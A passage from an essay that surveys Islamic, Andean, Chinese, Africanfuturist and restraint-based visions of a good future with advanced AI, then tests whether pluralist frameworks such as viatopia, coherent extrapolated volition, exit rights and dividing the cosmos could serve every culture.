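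In *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) want Muslims to judge an AI system's purpose and design before it spreads, which they think scholars failed to do with social media. They propose weighing how it would benefit or harm five things that Islamic law protects: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Preventing harm generally comes before securing benefits, so if an AI tutor improved children's learning but exposed them to harmful content, protecting them would come first. AbuTaleb and colleagues also compare AI developers to physicians, whom Islamic law held liable for harm they could have foreseen.

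Chaudhary (2024), in *The Future and the Artificial*, is more hostile. He compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who made ropes and staffs look like living snakes, and training AI on human culture to melting down a people's heirlooms to make the golden calf. In the future he considers good, individuals and communities can refuse AI "without any disadvantage".

The strategies that follow are fairly specific. AbuTaleb and colleagues would make companies pay for foreseeable harm, and Chaudhary's position implies a legal right to deal with a human official, teacher or doctor. The National's *The Islamic world should establish a Fatwa Council for AI* (2025) calls for a religious body to issue rulings. The newspaper is based in Abu Dhabi, which also has the first graduate university devoted to AI. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and wants to be among the industry's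 leaders. Although Muslims wrote that plan, it is a government's plan for its economy rather than an Islamic account of the good life.

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from Muslims. Inayatullah thinks states that claim to speak for Islam have made it defensive towards the West and harsh towards their own people. He retells a story by Gulzar Haider, who dreams of waking in 2020 among men who call one another brother but quote only their own masters. They live in a city of separate tents, and the few who think freely have been cast out. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, Abdelnour (2025) objects that Muslims have mostly asked how AI challenges the mind, although Islam also treats the heart as a centre of knowledge and moral judgement.

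Macrostrategists seem to have overlooked these futures more than rejected them, although the Future of Life Institute did publish Chaudhary's essay. Liability for foreseeable harm is ordinary law in many countries and could survive competition if the major AI powers all adopted it. AbuTaleb and colleagues recognise this difficulty and mention Anthropic's retreat from safety limits it had set only for itself. Chaudhary's condition is harder to meet. If AI doctors become much better than human ones, people who refuse them will be at a disadvantage regardless of the law. A government could still keep clinics and offices with human staff open, so that people who refused AI could get treatment and pensions.

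### Buen vivir and the pluriverse

*Buen vivir*, Spanish for "good living", refers to several related Andean ideas, including the Kichwa *sumak kawsay* and the Aymara *suma qamaña*. Supporters hold that people live well in balance with their community and the land, not by accumulating more. *Buen Vivir* (Gudynas, 2011) treats it as a political platform that different alternatives to development can share. *Deconstruction and Genealogy of Latin American Good Living (Buen Vivir)* (2017) distinguishes three versions, which come from Indigenous thinkers, socialists and ecological critics of development.

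The wider idea of a pluriverse draws on the Zapatistas, Indigenous rebels in southern Mexico who wrote in 1996 that they wanted "a world in which many worlds fit". Kothari, Salleh, Escobar and colleagues took this up in *Pluriverse* (2019), a dictionary of about a hundred short entries on ways of living that reject a single path of development, among them buen vivir, ubuntu, degrowth and Jain ecology. They list transhumanism, digital tools and geo-engineering as "reformist solutions", but put free software among the initiatives they favour. So they do not object to every use of computers, and they seem to care a good deal about who controls them.

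Researchers have begun to work out what part AI might play in these futures. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025), a study with citizens and health professionals in Latin America, proposes a pluriversal approach to health chatbots. It borrows the philosopher Ivan Illich's idea of "conviviality", in which tools support people's independence and help them live together. Latinoamérica21's *From artificial intelligence to artificial wisdom* sets out a hope for "artificial wisdom", meaning AI that includes the knowledge of Latin America's more than 800 Indigenous peoples, many of whom have poor access to digital technology. *Towards a Cosmotechnical AI* also draws on Indigenous cosmologies and suggests that artists could help transform technology.

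A strategist who accepted buen vivir would judge an AI system partly by the water, electricity and minerals it used and by what people living near the mines and data centres thought of it. Communities would own their data and perhaps their computers. Buen vivir would not require superintelligence, although a community might want good weather forecasts and a reliable health chatbot.

Ecuador put buen vivir into its constitution in 2008, along with rights for nature, and Bolivia did something similar in 2009. Both governments kept relying on oil, gas or mining. Viola Recasens (2014) criticises the concept for being vague, for idealising rural life in the Andes and for having little to do with either government's economic policy. Most Indigenous Bolivians now live in cities, as Links' *Pablo Solon on 'Vivir Bien'* points out. Even supporters worry about putting the idea into practice, and ALAI's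 *Good Life* describes how hard it is to write viable government plans that do not repeat what those supporters criticise.

Latin American feminists have criticised Buen Vivir, and *Critical reflection on the paradigm of “Buen Vivir”* (2025) draws on two of them, the Bolivian sociologist Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui and the Maya-Xinka activist Lorena Cabnal. Cabnal argues that Indigenous societies were patriarchal before the Spanish arrived, and that describing men and women as complementary parts of the cosmos can hide this. If she is right, returning power to a community could leave that power with its men.

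AI macrostrategists have barely discussed buen vivir, so they can hardly have rejected it. Many would probably doubt that it could survive competition, and Ecuador's experience partly supports that doubt. In 2007 its president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries paid $3.6 billion, about half the oil's value. By 2013 they had paid about $13 million, and Correa abandoned the plan. But in 2023, 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling there.

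Ecuador drilled because it was fairly poor and could not easily afford a sacrifice that would benefit everyone, not because a foreign army forced it to. Rich countries could have solved that problem with money. Wolfgang Sachs, who wrote the foreword to *Pluriverse*, makes a more awkward admission. He and his friends announced the end of the age of development in the early 1990s, but "world history did not follow suit". A global middle class bought cars, mobile phones and air conditioning instead. Competition between states may have encouraged this, but people also wanted those things.

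### Tianxia and China's plans for AI

The Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang has spent two decades reviving the idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven". He takes it from the Zhou dynasty, which came to power about 3,000 years ago, and argues that political thought should start from the whole world instead of from separate states. In a tianxia system nobody would be an outsider. In Zhao's idea of a good life, people coexist and care more about avoiding hostility than about getting the most for themselves.

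Zhao makes this precise by comparing two kinds of improvement. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, so a deal in which one country gains a trillion dollars and another gains nothing would qualify. He prefers what he calls Confucian improvement, in which each side gains only if the other gains too. By that standard, it would not be enough for an AI company to enrich its own country and leave Malawi no worse off.

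Chinese writers offer several accounts of AI's place in society. *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal on how people around the world picture intelligent machines, includes a chapter by Bing Song on Chinese philosophy. She suggests that people who see humans as part of nature, not above it, may find a thinking machine less threatening. In another chapter, the historians Zhang Baichun and Tian Miao discuss early Chinese thinkers' views of machinery, some of which were wary. In the *Zhuangzi*, a gardener who waters his plants from a jar hears about a device that would do the work far faster. He says he already knows about it but would be ashamed to use it, because people who rely on machines develop machine-like hearts.

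Zhao fears superintelligence. In a 2018 essay on AI, he argued that competition would drive people to develop it even if each of them could see the danger, and that stopping them would require a world constitution and institutions able to enforce it. Lifland and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without drawing on the Zhou dynasty.

A 2017 Chinese government plan set out to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, and the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for a 90% adoption rate for AI agents and smart devices by the same year. Officials also speak of a "community with a shared future for humankind", and in 2025 they proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The slogan sounds like tianxia, but the government guards China's sovereignty closely and has not offered to put Chinese laboratories under a world constitution.

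Chinese scholars have been among Zhao's strongest critics. The historian Ge Zhaoguang objects that the historical tianxia always had a centre and a border, with civilised people inside and barbarians outside, and that emperors maintained it by force. He suspects that some of its present admirers want a world order with China at the top. Another historian, Xu Jilin, would keep the idea but remove the centre and the hierarchy.

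Macrostrategists have considered the general form of this future, but seldom Zhao's version. In 2006 Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. The usual worry about a singleton is value lock-in, which also applies to tianxia. Zhao explains how members of a good world order would treat one another, but says much less about what would stop the strongest member from running it. In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, the United States controls a world government, and someone in Lagos might reasonably see little difference between that and a world government controlled by China.

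### Africanfuturist futures

The Nigerian-American novelist Nnedi Okorafor uses "Africanfuturism" for science fiction that is rooted first in Africa and does not centre on the West. She distinguishes it from Afrofuturism, which is mostly African-American, with the example of Wakanda, the hidden African country in the film *Black Panther*. Wakanda builds its first outpost in Oakland, California, in an Afrofuturist story, but in a neighbouring African country in an Africanfuturist one.

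These writers don't share one idea of the good life, but Okorafor often writes about people who travel very far and still belong somewhere. The heroine of *Binti* (2015) is a gifted mathematician from the Himba people of Namibia who runs away to a university on another planet. She keeps covering her skin with red clay, as Himba women do, and makes new clay after she arrives. This is transformation in Dator's sense, with spaceships and aliens, so not every omitted future is about restraint.

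In Okorafor's story "Spider the Artist", spider-like AI robots guard oil pipelines in the Niger Delta and kill villagers who come too close. Then one of them starts listening to a woman who plays the guitar. The robots are dangerous partly because they do what the oil companies and the government built them to do, so an AI that is aligned with its makers is not necessarily friendly to the villagers.

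In *Imagining AI*, the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that foreign technology companies are colonising Africa with algorithms, by collecting people's data for profit and presenting this as help. Her argument favours a strategy of ownership, in which Africans build systems for problems they have identified themselves. The African Union's continental AI strategy of 2024 also calls for African-led development, but it is a plan for governments, mostly about farming, health, education and skills. It does not address what Africans would want from a machine much cleverer than any human.

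The South African writer Mohale Mashigo argued in 2018 that Afrofuturism is not for Africans living in Africa, who need stories that start from their own cities, languages and folklore. Okorafor would agree about Afrofuturism. But she was born in the United States, and one could ask whether her own term, Africanfuturism, can cover what people in more than fifty countries imagine.

Strategists do consider fiction. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* recommends it, and names the *Culture* novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks as the example AI company leaders cite most often. Executives who found a good future in Banks could find a different one in Okorafor. Strategists mostly haven't read her fiction as strategy, though nobody has rejected her futures as unable to compete, since they contain plenty of advanced technology.

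### Societies that limit or decline advanced AI

People who want to limit AI disagree about how much of it to keep. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, would keep a great deal. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes building powerful tools but no system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Doctors could use an AI that designs drugs, for instance, but nobody could have one that runs a hospital, a company and an army. Governments would limit the computing power anyone could use and hold developers strictly liable for the most dangerous systems.

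In this future, a good life includes making one's own decisions. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* has a short entry on this idea, which treats agency as part of human wellbeing and not just a means to it. On that view, people who let a wise and kind machine make every important decision for them would lose something even if all the decisions were good.

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, show what a stricter version might look like. Each community considers whether a device would weaken family and neighbourly ties, and many allow a telephone in a shed at the end of the lane but not in the house. They object to the car because it would scatter people who they think ought to live close together. An Amish bishop would probably ask whether people with an AI assistant would still go next door for help.

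Such communities have dissenters. Amish churches have split repeatedly over which devices to allow, and some former members complain that their schooling, which stops at about fourteen, did not prepare them for other work. Among people who want limits on AI, some would lift them once researchers could show that superintelligence was safe, while others would never want superintelligence. A parent whose child had an incurable disease might support either group in principle and still ask how many years the limits would delay medical progress. AbuTaleb and colleagues' framework protects life as well as intellect, so anyone applying it would have to answer that question.

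Governments have also tried restraint. Bhutan banned television until 1999. No neighbour had used military threats to make it lift the ban, but its people had wanted to watch the football World Cup. A limit can fail because the people living under it stop believing in it, even when no rival forces them to give it up.

### Does competition make restraint impossible?

Macrostrategists have considered and doubted limited AI more clearly than the other four futures. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* covers one version, in which AI cures cancer but leaves most of life unchanged, in a single line: "probably unstable; someone pushes further".

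In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later led AI governance research at the Future of Humanity Institute, made a fuller argument about technology in general. Societies that adopt powerful technologies can defeat those that don't, as Britain defeated China in the Opium Wars. They can also outspend other societies or be imitated by them. Most of the world therefore ends up using these technologies, whatever people would have preferred.

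Japan is a well-known example of technological restraint. Its armies used guns heavily in the sixteenth century, but the Tokugawa shoguns, who kept the country at peace and largely closed to foreigners, restricted guns, and warriors went back to the sword. Historians disagree about how complete the change was, since many farmers kept guns to protect their crops. The restraint lasted more than two centuries and ended after a better-armed power, the United States, sent warships in 1853.

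This is a strong argument against a great power limiting AI on its own. It applies less to the Amish, who have no army and have never needed one, because they live in a country that has one and mostly respects their choices. A small society could decline AI in the same way if someone more powerful protected it and kept their own AI systems under control. The society would have to trust its protector a great deal.

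Great powers could also hold back together. Suppose two countries each choose whether to build superintelligence, and these invented scores show how good the result is for the country choosing:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 4 | 1 |

Building scores one point more than holding back, whatever the rival does. Both therefore build and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back.

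Inspections can change this. If inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a secret project early enough for the rival to build too, cheating on an agreement is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. This is less than 3 if *p* is greater than one third, so on these numbers inspections can work even if inspectors usually fail to catch a secret project in time.

Fear of the technology can also change the incentive to cheat. If a superintelligence has a probability *q* of killing everyone, and a government scores that outcome at −10, building alone is worth 4 − 14*q*. This is less than the 3 it gets from keeping the agreement when *q* is above about 7%. A government that believed the risk was 10% would have no reason to cheat, even without inspectors, but one that put it at 2% still would. If the risk really is high, research that convinced governments of this could therefore do as much for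 a treaty as better inspections.

The historical record is mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are only nine today. But the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret program to make them. AI might be easier to inspect than germs at first, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. As algorithms improve, however, training an equally capable model will take less hardware, and *p* will fall unless inspectors improve too.

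Limits on AI would also face steady economic pressure. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people will keep turning AI tools into agents, because a system that can act on its own advice is more useful than one that has to wait for a person. Countries would have to constantly enforce Aguirre's distinction between tools and agents, even if none of them wanted to fight.

Restraint would be difficult, but that is a poor reason to leave it out while including other visions that are at least as hard to enforce. A cosmic bargain would require a superintelligence to keep its word to much weaker beings for billions of years. The post raises this problem and still gives the bargain its own cluster. By contrast, governments that agreed not to build a superintelligence would have to restrain only people.

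Macrostrategists take temporary restraint seriously. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes, among other things, delaying events that might force civilisation onto a single path. Permanent restraint is harder because even a small risk of failure accumulates over time. A treaty with a 1% chance of failing each year has about an even chance of lasting 69 years. Those odds would discourage somebody who wanted humanity never to build a superintelligence, though somebody who wanted to leave the decision to her grandchildren might think them a good start.

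## Whether a pluralist framework can serve every culture

Many macrostrategists would like to leave the biggest decisions to later generations, and this gives them their best reply to the charge of cultural narrowness. They can say that they only have to choose a process that keeps many futures open, rather than a particular future. A Muslim jurist, a Yolŋu elder and a total utilitarian could then each argue for the future they want.

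The pluralist reply is strong because it accepts most of the criticism. If a strategist in Oxford cannot know what people in Lagos would count as a good future, she has a reason not to choose one for them. But somebody still has to decide who takes part in the process, what they may ask for and how to settle their disputes, and these decisions will suit some ways of life better than others.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

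MacAskill wants viatopia to put society in a good position to choose its future later. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he contrasts this aim with utopianism and piecemeal reform. Utopians design an ideal society, and later generations usually find the design appalling. Piecemeal reformers solve the most urgent problem and then the next, but superintelligence could bring many huge problems at once, which they would have no way to rank. He compares his preferred approach to that of a lost traveller who climbs to higher ground, which helps wherever she needs to go. In a fuller description, quoted in *Why viatopia is important*, he hopes for a society where "many different moral points of view can flourish".

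MacAskill describes the higher ground using an idea from the American philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that a rational person wants whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill's provisional list for whole societies includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, technological capability, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well, such as keeping options open and organising debates so that better arguments win.

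Nearly everyone wants to avoid war and catastrophe, but abundance and technological capability are less neutral. An Amish bishop might think that enormous wealth makes it harder to live a good life. Thomas Nagel raised a similar objection to Rawls in 1973, arguing that primary goods are less useful to people who believe a good life is possible only in a particular kind of society. MacAskill could reply that a rich society can leave its wealth unused, but every member would have to resist using it.

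The long reflection, which MacAskill and Ord proposed earlier, is one form viatopia could take. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that the plan may be circular, because making humanity safe enough to reflect could require permanent decisions about world government, space and AI, the same decisions people were supposed to reflect on. It is also unclear who would declare the reflection finished.

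A long debate harms some people much more than others. A language with forty elderly speakers may die out in twenty years, while distant galaxies would still be there after 10,000 years.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

An AI might instead work out what people would conclude if they did reflect. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his "volition" is box B, so a helpful friend would not simply hand him box A.

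Yudkowsky then extends the idea to everyone alive. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. An AI would predict how each person's wishes would change under these conditions and act where the resulting wishes agreed. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused preference held by 60%, so agreement would not mean a majority vote. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the system should stop safely. The system would also be only a starting point, since it could be replaced if people's extrapolated wishes favored something else.

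Yudkowsky wanted to avoid imposing his own morality, and wrote that programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He imagined unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers asking themselves what they would advise an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. He thought they would advise including the whole world, since such a programmer would never agree to include only Islam, and he took that advice himself. He also refused to extrapolate what each person would become alone in a padded cell, because people develop by living with others, a choice Menkiti might have approved of.

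But as Yudkowsky admits, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." His process starts from people who are alive now. Remembered ancestors, whom Menkiti counted as persons, would matter only as much as the living wanted them to. Yudkowsky warns that people should rarely extrapolate one another's wishes, because they are bad at it and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He hopes a machine could do it better. Missionaries and colonial officials also told people what they would want once they knew more, so some peoples would need a lot of evidence before trusting the machine.

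### Why reflection may not end in agreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that careful reflection would bring most people to the same values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they argue that present agreement about health and wealth is little evidence that people share deeper values, because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone was rich and healthy, people who valued bliss would start to build different lives from people who valued getting what they wanted. Similarly, two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after walking ten metres in any direction, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

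They also doubt that the spread of liberal values shows that people are discovering moral truth. They write that modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China. Pressure also explains some of the agreement. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, after the American government had pushed hard for the church to give it up.

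Two leading macrostrategists already accept that their own society's values may be partly an accident. They also suspect that most people would not want to follow open-ended reflection wherever it led. For example, someone might buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that endless reflection would stop them from putting their partner ahead of a stranger.

Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in trade. A millionaire who longs to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can get most of them by paying owners who care less. Similarly, people with ordinary ideas of a good life could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians took every other reachable galaxy.

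*Stratified Utopia* turns this into a plan for dividing the cosmos into shells around Earth. The inner shells would serve "mundane" values, such as family life, parties and sacred sites, which need limited resources close to home. The outer shells would serve "exotic" values, such as maximising wellbeing, for which more is always better and distance hardly matters. The essay puts the chance of something like this at about 5%.

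An example shows why such a trade can work. Suppose villagers value everything near Earth at 99 points and the rest of the universe at 1, while utilitarians value them the other way around. If they split both regions equally, each side gets 50 points, but if the villagers take the region near Earth and the utilitarians take the rest, each side gets 99.

The trade works only because the two sides want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that two people who both value worship but have different gods may gain less from bargaining with each other than either would with an environmentalist. They cannot combine their goals, because they agree that nobody can worship both gods at once. Bargaining also makes threats possible. Somebody who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. Even a few threats carried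 out could destroy much of the future's value.

### Nozick's framework and the right to leave

Exit rights allow people to live by different values without first agreeing on how to divide the universe. The idea draws heavily on the American philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) explains that Nozick thought it impossible to achieve all social and political goods at once, because the world one person would most like to live in is never exactly the one another person would choose.

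Nozick therefore proposed a framework in which people can form whatever communities they like. A commune and a strict religious order could be neighbours, each with rules the other would hate. The framework would keep the peace between them and protect everyone's freedom to leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he saw this partly as a way to make discoveries. He compared people who try to design the best society for all time to cavemen attempting the same thing. Communities would instead compete for members, and people would learn what suited them by trying it.

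A pluralist framework would have room for people who wanted only to live in their own way and for missionaries who hoped to persuade everyone else, but not for what Nozick called imperialistic utopians, who would force everyone into one pattern. He replied to them that nobody can satisfy everyone, especially people who are dissatisfied unless everybody lives as they do.

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) considers Nozick's vision the closest thing to a consensus among people who write about good futures after AGI. It is appealing because a planner has to decide only whether an Amish person can leave, not whether the Amish are right. But it requires an authority strong enough to make every community let its members leave, and *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that nobody could leave that authority's jurisdiction.

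Leaving also takes money, knowledge and somewhere to go. Nozick recognised that children would have to learn about other ways of life, although their parents might consider that knowledge harmful. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that girls in patriarchal communities often have the strongest reasons to leave and the least chance of doing so, because their families marry them off early or give them little schooling. The "firewalls" in *Stratified Utopia* might protect old customs, but they would also keep information about the outer shells from people in the inner ones, who could not choose to move to places they had never heard of.

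### What the processes take for granted

The proposals share four assumptions, though none depends equally on all of them.

| | Individuals are the unit of choice | Open options are good | Reflection leads towards the truth | Goods can be divided or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viatopia and the long reflection | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yes | Until wishes agree | Largely | No |
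| Exit rights | Yes | Yes | No | People must be able to move |
| Dividing the cosmos | No | No | No | Yes |

If only individuals can choose, a people matters only through its members. Any speaker of a language can decide alone to stop using it, but its survival depends on others continuing to speak it. Someone who thinks that relationships make people who they are could also object that a right to leave protects her ability to separate from others, which is the part of herself she values least.

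Keeping options open can conflict with commitments that people value because they close options. A nun who takes lifelong vows does not want to review them every year. To a people who believe they have a covenant with God, an open-ended debate about whether to keep it might seem like a betrayal.

Believers in a revealed religion may value reflection highly and still reject its role in the long reflection. Many Muslims believe that careful reasoning helps people understand and apply what God has revealed, but cannot show that the revelation was wrong. They could take part in the debate, but could not promise to accept its outcome, whatever it was.

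A pluralist framework has the most trouble with goods that people cannot divide or move. *Stratified Utopia* recognises that a simulation or a similar site elsewhere cannot replace Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges for people who hold them sacred. The essay treats this as encouraging, since people who want sacred places on Earth will leave the galaxies to others, but there is much less reason for optimism when two groups want the same place.

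### Two peoples and one spring

Suppose the hill people have buried their dead beside a spring for centuries. Every autumn they bring food to their ancestors' graves, and a child becomes a member of the group by drinking the spring's water in front of them. Another group, the pilgrims, believes that God spoke to its founder at this spring, and its law forbids offerings to the dead on holy ground. Both groups have good evidence of a long connection with the place, and neither can prove that it came first.

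A pluralist framework could offer them exit, a lottery or a share of distant resources.

| Remedy | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Each person's freedom to leave their community | For those who go, the tie to the graves or shrine |
| Lottery | Equal chances, and peace if both sides accept the result | The losers' rites at the spring |
| Distant resources | The losers' wealth, and perhaps their numbers | The losers' tie to the place, and perhaps their dignity |

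If a young woman among the hill people no longer believed in the ancestors and wanted a different life, exit would help her, but it would not settle who should have the spring. If all the hill people left together, they could take their songs and language, but they would leave their dead behind, and no more children could join the people in the proper way.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls a lottery the standard answer when two groups claim one holy site, but adds that nobody has worked out how to run or enforce one. Lotteries are impartial and have religious precedent. In the Book of Joshua, the Israelites divide land among their tribes by lot, but they cast the lots before God and take the result as God's decision. A modern lottery instead implies that neither side has the better claim, so both groups would have to deny something they believe to take part.

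If both groups value the spring at 99 points and everything else together at 1, using the scale from the earlier trade, each side can expect 50 points on average before the draw. Afterwards, the winners have at least 99 points and the losers have at most 1, even if the losers receive all the other galaxies. The hill people might also refuse to score their ancestors at all.

Real disputes suggest that a generous offer can make a conflict worse. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the United States had taken in 1877. The Sioux have refused the money, now worth well over a billion dollars with interest, because they want the land. In a 2007 study, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented possible peace deals to Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees and students. Among people who considered the disputed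 issue sacred, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence. These participants were less hostile when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

A dispute in the Indian city of Ayodhya was close to this example. Many Hindus believe the god Rama was born on a site where a mosque had stood since the sixteenth century. A Hindu crowd demolished the mosque in 1992. In 2010 a court divided the land three ways, and all the main parties appealed. In 2019 the Supreme Court gave the whole site for a Hindu temple and ordered the government to provide five acres elsewhere for a mosque. One Muslim body accepted the land, while other Muslim leaders said they had wanted justice, not a gift. The ruling settled who owned the site, but the new land did not replace the old mosque for people who had prayed there.

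Groups sometimes share a sacred site. Six Christian churches use the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem under detailed customs about who may pray or clean in each part of it and when, and two Muslim families look after the key and the door. The monks have occasionally fought, but the arrangement has lasted for generations. The hill people and the pilgrims might be able to share if the pilgrims' scholars decided that offerings outside a certain wall were permissible. Only the pilgrims could make that decision, and getting more of the galaxies would be a poor reason to make it.

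### Group rights and agreement for different reasons

A pluralist could protect peoples as well as individuals. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka defends rights that shield a minority from the larger society's decisions, but opposes most rights that let a group restrict its own members' basic freedoms. Such a rule would stop an outside majority from selling the spring and a single hill person from trading it for a planet. The United Nations adopted a declaration in 2007 that protects Indigenous peoples from being removed from their lands without their free, prior and informed consent.

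Group rights can hurt people inside the group. In the 1970s Julia Martinez, a member of Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, challenged a rule that denied membership to the children of women who married outsiders but not to the children of men who did. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that federal courts could not hear her case, largely out of respect for the pueblo's self-government. Group rights also don't settle who should have the spring if both the hill people and the pilgrims have group rights to it.

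Another Canadian philosopher, Charles Taylor, looked for a way people could agree on rules without agreeing on the reasons for them. In a 1990s paper, he described such an "unforced consensus" on human rights. His example was reformers in Thailand who supported democracy and human rights because of Buddhist teachings on non-violence rather than a Western philosophy of the individual. Taylor hoped that people who agreed in this way would go on to learn why others accepted the same rules.

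Rawls called a similar idea an overlapping consensus, in which each side has reasons within its own beliefs to keep the rules even when it could win. The pilgrims might refuse to take the spring by force because they think God has no use for forced worship, and the hill people because they think bloodshed dishonours the dead. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which lasts only until one side becomes strong enough to break it. The difference would matter a great deal if advanced AI suddenly made one side much stronger.

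Rawls designed this idea for citizens of a democracy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he asked what rules different societies could accept. The parties to that agreement were peoples, including some that were not liberal but respected basic human rights and consulted their members. So even a leading liberal philosopher accepted that groups, and not only individuals, could take part in such an agreement.

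The hill people and the pilgrims could probably agree to ban violence, leave the graves alone and keep developers away. That agreement would be valuable, like the treaty to prevent extinction that a longtermist and a good ancestor could both sign, but they would still disagree about whether anyone may bring food to the dead.

Defenders of pluralism can answer that any rule for living together excludes something. Rawls, following Isaiah Berlin, wrote that there is "no social world without loss". If the hill people made the rules, the pilgrims would lose, so the fact that a framework fails some group does not refute it.

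This is true, but it means that pluralists cannot call their process neutral. They should say who is likely to lose and let those people help write the rules. They can also distinguish replaceable losses from irreplaceable ones, since a company that fails to get one galaxy can use another but the hill people cannot replace their graves. A good rule might keep irreplaceable places out of any trade unless the people attached to them agreed, and let markets or treaties deal with the rest. This rule would protect the spring from a mining company but not from the pilgrims.

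### Who would take part

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the result of bargaining depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose two countries can share 100 units of resources if they agree, but if they don't, the stronger will keep 80 and the weaker will get nothing. If they split the 20 units gained by agreeing equally, the stronger country gets 90 and the weaker gets 10. This split is fair in one sense, but the stronger country is still 80 units ahead. A country with no AI industry would start from nothing, like the weaker country here.

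Voting has different dangers. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could ban things it hardly cares about but a minority values highly. In a world assembly with one seat per million people, the Navajo Nation, with about 400,000 members, would be too small to fill even one of the more than 8,000 seats. If each state had a seat instead, the Navajo would depend on the United States to speak for them about the Moon. Giving every people a veto would protect small groups, but it would also let a single group block a treaty to prevent extinction. Vetoes would work better if they covered only decisions about a people's own land, graves and children, though neighbours would argue about which decisions counted.

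Ramsahoye proposes a virtual parliament in which AI systems represent cultures. An AI could attend thousands of meetings without needing a visa, but if its developers trained it mainly on books by missionaries and anthropologists, it would represent the hill people as outsiders described them. The hill people would need the power to correct or dismiss it, and they would have to agree on who could use that power. Young women who wanted to leave might want their own representative.

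Some interested parties, such as the dead, the unborn and rivers, can take part only through living people. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* asks whether digital minds and animals should count as well. The Whanganui River already has guardians, and a world process could use guardians too, but whoever chose them would have a good deal of influence over the result.

The process might also have to start soon. If Lifland and colleagues have their dates right, nobody will have time to set up a parliament of peoples before the first agreements on AI. Negotiators could limit those agreements to preventing a takeover and banning permanent claims in space, and leave other questions until more people can take part.

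### Whether diversity would survive free choice

Even if everyone had a say and a right to leave, many ways of life might disappear without anyone using force. Suppose a village has a hundred families, and one leaves for a job in the city. A second family would have stayed with 99 others but not with 98, so it leaves too. A third would have stayed with 98 others but not with 97, and so on, down to the last family, which would have stayed with one neighbour but now has none. All hundred families leave, although 99 of them would have stayed if everyone else had.

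Small languages often decline in a similar way. Parents raise their children in a larger language because it will help them find work, and each decision is reasonable. Good AI translation could make it easier to keep a small language, while AI tutors that taught well only in English or Mandarin would make it harder.

Freedom to leave does not always weaken a community. Young Amish people decide for themselves whether to join the church, yet the Amish have grown about eightyfold since 1900, when they numbered only about 5,000. Their families are large, and most of the children stay. The Shakers, another American Christian group that lived apart, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century but have only a handful today, because they were celibate and stopped attracting enough converts. The Amish outlasted them because of these differences in births and membership, not because they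 showed that their beliefs were better.

A community can lose members for reasons that have little to do with how good life is there, which is a problem for Nozick's idea that competition between communities helps people discover what is good for them. He observed that only about 6% of adult Israelis in the 1970s had chosen to live in a kibbutz, a type of collective settlement, and took this as evidence of how few people would freely choose socialism. It may have been, but people's choices also depend on where their friends live, what they learned at school and which jobs pay.

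Ramsahoye describes what could happen after AGI in terms of how well communities pass on their cultures and how easily people and ideas move between them.

| | Movement is difficult | Movement is easy |
|---|---|---|
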